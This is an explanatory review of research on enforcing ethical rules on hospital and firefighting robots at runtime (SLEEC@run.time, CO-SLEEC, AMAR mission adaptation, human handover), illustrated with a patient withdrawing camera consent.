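One rule resembles Mara's case. If a patient is not ready at mealtime, the robot reminds her to eat. There are exceptions if she is asleep, if she is in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), and if she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. Because each exception depends on the ones before it, the robot does the following:

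| Patient | Not at risk of hypoglycaemia | At risk of hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Reminds her to eat | Reminds her to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wakes her gently, and alerts the nurse if this takes over five minutes | The same |
| In REM sleep | Lets her sleep and informs the nurse | Alerts the nurse |

The robot therefore alerts the nurse to the risk immediately only if the patient is in REM sleep. Food treats low blood sugar, so a reminder may be enough for someone who is awake, but a nurse would probably want to know. If the outermost exception takes priority, as Calinescu and colleagues interpret it, the robot would alert her in all three cases.

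Another rule seems to contain a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. The published rule adds "unless permission was not asked", in which case the robot does nothing. Read literally, this lets the robot ask only if it has already asked. The exception was probably meant for cases where the robot had already asked.

### What the tests measured

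The researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions and listed the obligations that the rules should produce in each. The software's output matched the list every time. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules as written, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests would not reveal a mistake like the one about the warm room.

The robot received each obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a condition changed, and always within 104 milliseconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels about four centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so the delay matters little at a patient's door. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the delay, and passing messages and updating records took most of the rest.

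The tests used a small TurtleBot 4, which the researchers call a "worst-case" platform because its computer is weak. However, the enforcement software ran on a powerful workstation connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, and simulated readings replaced the robot's sensors. The tests therefore do not measure how long a real robot needs to recognize that someone has refused, and they do not cover a lost connection.

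To test the software on larger rule sets, the researchers generated 110 artificial sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest one in the earlier study by Feng and colleagues, so speed is unlikely to be a problem in a hospital.

The researchers also tried one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked the user how to proceed. This prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the five-minute limit for waking a patient or the 45-minute deadline on the ward.

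### Changing the rules of a firefighting drone

In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers use the firefighting drone from the earlier section on SLEEC rules to show how rules could change during operation. In their process, people revise the rules, software translates and checks them, and the running enforcer receives the new version, while the drone's own program stays the same. The paper does not measure this process, so it is unclear how new rules would affect an obligation already under way, such as a four-minute ban on calling for help.

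The project's web page, GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario*, includes the executable rules and one run. The drone starts its camera at 10°C with a person nearby, and about 40 milliseconds later the software requires it to fly home. The developers switched off three of the five rules in the code, noting that two were redundant and that there was a conflict between rules.

Translating a rule into code can also change its meaning. One rule forbids the drone to go home within five minutes of sounding its alarm, but the code requires it to go home after five minutes. A drone that stayed to fight the fire for ten minutes would obey the original rule but break the translated one. This rule is among those switched off, so the mistake did not affect the run, but someone who revises rules during a mission has little time to notice such a mistake.

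The exception for temperatures above 35°C, which leaves the drone free to film, raises a similar problem. In the paper, the exception imposes no obligation, but the code on the web page imposes one named "do nothing". If the executor treated that name as an instruction, the drone would stop filming when it had found a fire.

De Sanctis and colleagues write that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognized norms rather than individual preferences. The longer paper on the rehabilitation robot, however, suggests updating the rules to fit particular users. On the ward, the shared consent rule suggested earlier, which depends on each patient's answer, would be simpler because nobody would have to revise and recheck the rules each time a patient changed her mind.

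Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, add an "unless–until" clause that temporarily suspends a rule. For example, if a hospital requires robots to announce themselves at the door, it could suspend that rule from the moment a patient asks for quiet until she wakes up.

### Building the rules into the robot's program

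CO-SLEEC puts the rules inside the robot's own tasks instead of in a separate enforcer. It uses context-oriented programming, in which one function has several versions and the current context determines which one runs (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*). Each "unless" clause becomes a layer with its own version of the function.

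The curtain rule from earlier has a basic version, which opens the curtains, and two layers, one for undressed users and one for distressed users. A "context listener" watches for changes, and another component switches the layers on and off. At most one layer per rule is active at a time. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs the active layer's version of the rule.

| | SLEEC@run.time | CO-SLEEC |
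|---|---|---|
| Where the rules act | In software outside the robot's normal program | In the tasks themselves |
| What happens when a condition changes | The software computes obligations, which can replace planned tasks | A different layer becomes active |
| What a new exception requires | A revised rule model, if the robot already has the necessary abilities | A revised rule and a new version of the task |

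CO-SLEEC makes it easier for a programmer to see everything a task might do, but it has a disadvantage when conditions change during a task. As Casadei and colleagues describe it, the robot selects a version of the task when the triggering event occurs. If Mara withdraws consent after R1 has started a task in her room, a new layer becomes active, but the version already running may continue unless the programmer has built in a way to interrupt it.

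The full paper, *Operationalising Normative Rules in Autonomous Robotic Systems through Context-Oriented Programming*, adds two reusable Python libraries and evaluates correctness, efficiency and ease of maintenance in scenarios with assistive robots.

### Switching to another way of completing the mission

Enforcement can keep R1 out of a room, but Mara still needs her medicine. SLEEC@run.time leaves replanning to the robot and the interplay between obligations and planning to future work. Without replanning, R1 might back away from the door, resume its errand once no rule applies, and return to the door.

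*Handling uncertainty in the specification of autonomous multi-robot systems through mission adaptation* (Filippone, Autili and Pelliccione, 2024) lets designers mark a task as adaptable and attach several sub-missions to it. During the mission, robots run "trigger functions", pieces of code that assess the surroundings and select the most suitable sub-mission. For Mara's medicine, the sub-missions might be delivery by R1, by R2 and by the nurse. A trigger function could choose among them based on whether Mara consents, whether she is awake and who is free.

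The method worked in a simulated use case. But designers have to think of the alternatives and write each trigger function themselves, so an ethical preference affects the choice only if they include it. *Assured mission adaptation of UAVs*, by Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, uses controller synthesis instead of a fixed list of alternatives. This guarantees a correct transition from the old mission goals to the new ones, even if nobody foresaw the change.

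The transition itself can be dangerous. *Assured Mission Adaptation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Romeiro de Moraes, 2025) gives a hospital example in which a robot carrying a laboratory sample breaks down and another has to take over. For safety, a robot may open its drawer only beside a nurse or in the laboratory, so the robots cannot transfer the sample in a corridor without breaking this rule.

The thesis presents AMAR, a framework that relaxes the rule only while the robots involved are quiescent, meaning they have stopped in a safe position, are not in the middle of any other task, and meet the conditions for the change. AMAR moves the team from normal operation to a quiescing mode and then to an adapting mode, in which the drawer may open. If the robots do not reach a safe state before a deadline, AMAR cancels the change and notifies the human operators. Before the mission, engineers use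 NASA's FRET tool to check that a controller could meet all the requirements in each mode.

In simulation, AMAR succeeded in 46 of 50 cases and a simpler method in 25. All the difference came from the 25 cases in which the first robot already had the sample. AMAR succeeded in 21 of these. The simpler method failed in all of them because its robots opened the drawer away from the nurse and the laboratory, which the original rule forbade. AMAR's robots did the same, but under a rule that allowed it during a transfer. Romeiro de Moraes adds that without quiescence the robots could not properly secure the sample. Still, the success rates mainly show the value of planning an exception in advance.

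In a separate test with recorded signals, AMAR's monitors detected 773 of 1,000 violations and raised false alarms in 17 of 100 runs without violations. The thesis reports a precision of 98 percent, but this figure is inflated because the test contained ten times as many violations as clean runs. Some errors involved timing, as the monitors took two readings per second and could miss a signal that lasted a tenth of a second. On the ward, software should therefore store a patient's "no" until every robot has received it.

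It is harder to guarantee that a team will stay safe and able to finish its task when robots join or leave. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still treats how to do this as an open question.

### When a robot should ask a person

When no alternative in the specification is acceptable, or the software cannot tell which one is, adjustable autonomy moves the decision to a person. In HALO, users control how decisions are divided between machines and people. Memon (2023) planned a controller that would adjust a system's autonomy according to the user's ethical profile. *Hybrid Autonomy* (Melis, de Sanctis and Inverardi, 2025) proposes levels of control that change with the context and with soft-ethical factors, but it presents a vision rather than a tested system.

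Older research on "transfer of control" offers more exact rules. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), transfer-of-control strategies weigh decision quality against delay and coordination overhead, and related models assess when missing information justifies asking a question.

Suppose R2 is 80 percent sure that Mara is awake, and the penalty for waking her by mistake is 10 points. Asking the nurse would settle the matter and avoid an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Interrupting the nurse carries a penalty of 1 point, plus half a point for each minute of waiting. If the nurse usually answers within a minute, the penalty for asking is about 1.5 points, so asking is worthwhile. If she takes four minutes, the penalty is 3 points, and by this calculation R2 does better to go in without asking.

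Mara would then get less protection because the nurse is busy. That may be acceptable for a mild preference, but not if Mara has said that nobody may wake her. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* similarly argues that greater autonomy should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen. A hard constraint should therefore stay in force however long the nurse takes, and R2 should wait or find someone else to ask.

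Tiredness has a similar effect on when people take control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a robot that keeps control until the advantage of human control reaches a threshold, which rises as the person becomes less likely to step in. Other things being equal, the threshold is three times as high for someone with a 30 percent chance of stepping in as for someone with a 90 percent chance. A tired or trusting operator therefore leaves the robot in charge for longer than an alert one. A ward that relies on the nurse to notice problems will get less supervision from her at the end of a night shift, so the robots should consult her at specified points.

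### Who decides, and what happens if nobody answers

The right person depends on the decision. The nurse can judge whether Mara is asleep, but she cannot consent to the camera on Mara's behalf if Mara is able to decide for herself. A hospital could specify the cases like this:

| Situation | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mara says "not now", and it is unclear what she means | Mara | The robot stays out |
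| The sensor cannot tell whether she is asleep | The nurse | The robot waits and asks again before the medicine is due |
| Her sleep conflicts with an urgent drug | The nurse or a doctor | The request goes to another clinician |
| Mara's wish conflicts with Tom's | The nurse | The robots follow the hospital's published rule |
| Two hospital rules conflict | Whoever is in charge of the ward | The robots take the safest action that staff have approved |

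The rule language of SLEEC@run.time can express part of this. A rule can require an action within a time limit and name another action as a fallback, such as alerting the nurse if the patient does not wake up. But the fallback is a single action with no fallback of its own, and the robot meets its obligation by sending the alert, even if the nurse never sees it. To cover that case, the hospital would need another rule for alerts that go unanswered for a certain time.

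"Human control" can also mean different things to the person affected. A survey in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) distinguishes household robots programmed by the manufacturer, programmed by the user, driven by a remote operator, and driven by the user. If R1 got stuck in Mara's room and passed control to a remote operator, a stranger would see her through its camera. For Mara, that could be worse than leaving the robot in control. A specification should therefore apply her preferences to each handover, as it would to any other action.

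### Mara withdraws consent at the door

Suppose that Mara agreed this morning to let R1 use its camera in her room. The planner therefore chose plan A, in which R1 brings the medicine while the nurse walks with Tom. The hospital has this rule, in a format close to that of SLEEC@run.time:

```
RULE W1
IF R1 is at a patient's door OR R1 is in a patient's room
THEN keep the camera's warning light on
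UNLESS the patient does not consent to the camera
  IN WHICH CASE turn the camera off AND move away from the room
```

Twelve minutes into the mission, R1 reaches the door and Mara calls out that she does not want the camera after all. Combining the methods above, the robots could respond as follows:

1. R1's microphone picks up the refusal, and the monitor changes Mara's consent to false.
2. The enforcer runs the rules again. About a tenth of a second later, R1 receives an obligation to turn its camera off and move away, which replaces its plan to enter.
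3. R1 stops in the corridor with the medicine in its closed drawer. This is a safe state in which to change the mission.
4. A trigger function compares the alternatives. The nurse would not be back before the deadline. R2 is free and has no camera, and since Mara has just spoken, she is probably awake.
5. R2 arrives at minute 16. A temporary exception allows R1 to open its drawer in the corridor, and R2 takes the medicine.
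6. R2 checks again that Mara is awake and goes in at minute 17, well within the 45 minutes.

No published system appears to carry out this whole sequence, but existing work includes a counterpart to each step. The rule would also work if Mara withdrew her consent after R1 reached her bedside. The original SLEEC language would need a separate rule for this, but SLEEC@run.time runs the rules again whenever a condition changes, and "R1 is in a patient's room" would still be true.

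R1 needs another sensor, such as a laser scanner, to move away safely with its camera off. The speech software might also not understand Mara when she refuses, which would override her decision, or it might mistake a remark to a visitor for a refusal, which would waste a few minutes. Because overriding her is worse, R1 should react to anything that sounds like a refusal and then ask her to confirm it. The rule also doesn't affect any earlier recordings of her. A rule like the rehabilitation robot's could stop the hospital from sharing them, but deleting them would need a separate rule.

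If Mara had whispered her refusal and fallen asleep again, the trigger function would have no good option. R2 would have to wake her, and the nurse would be late. A person should make this decision, and it would have to be the nurse, who is still walking with Tom.

### Interruptions, waiting and responsibility

Each question is reasonable on its own, but they add up. If 12 patients each receive medicine four times a day and one delivery in five raises a question, the nurse gets about ten questions a day about medicine alone. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites evidence that letting robots work at different levels of autonomy improves performance when one operator supervises several of them, but a nurse also has patients to look after. Robots could save non-urgent questions for a quiet moment and ask patients in advance about recurring situations.

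Blocking one robot can also hold up another. SLEEC@run.time treats the autonomous system as a single unit, so if each robot had its own enforcer, neither enforcer would account for the other robot's obligations. Suppose R1 must wait in the corridor until R2 collects the medicine, while R2 must stay out of any corridor where another robot has stopped. If R2 needs that corridor to reach the medicine, both robots will obey their rules and neither will move. Engineers could look for such cases before the mission by checking the two sets of rules together. During the mission, the ward would need a coordinator with a time limit, like the one in AMAR, that calls a person when the robots get stuck.

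Responsibility is harder to settle. If R2 asks the nurse whether to wake Mara and she taps "yes" while holding Tom's arm, the decision will be recorded as hers. But she may have had only five seconds and one line of text to go on, and the engineers chose what R2 would ask and when. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for not considering information that R2 had but did not show her.

The authority-switching model passes control to a person only when she takes it or when both sides agree, so a robot cannot force a decision on someone who is busy. On the ward, a decision could likewise remain the hospital's responsibility, with the agreed default in force, until the nurse accepts it. The record should include what R2 showed her, how long she had, and what would have happened if she had not answered.
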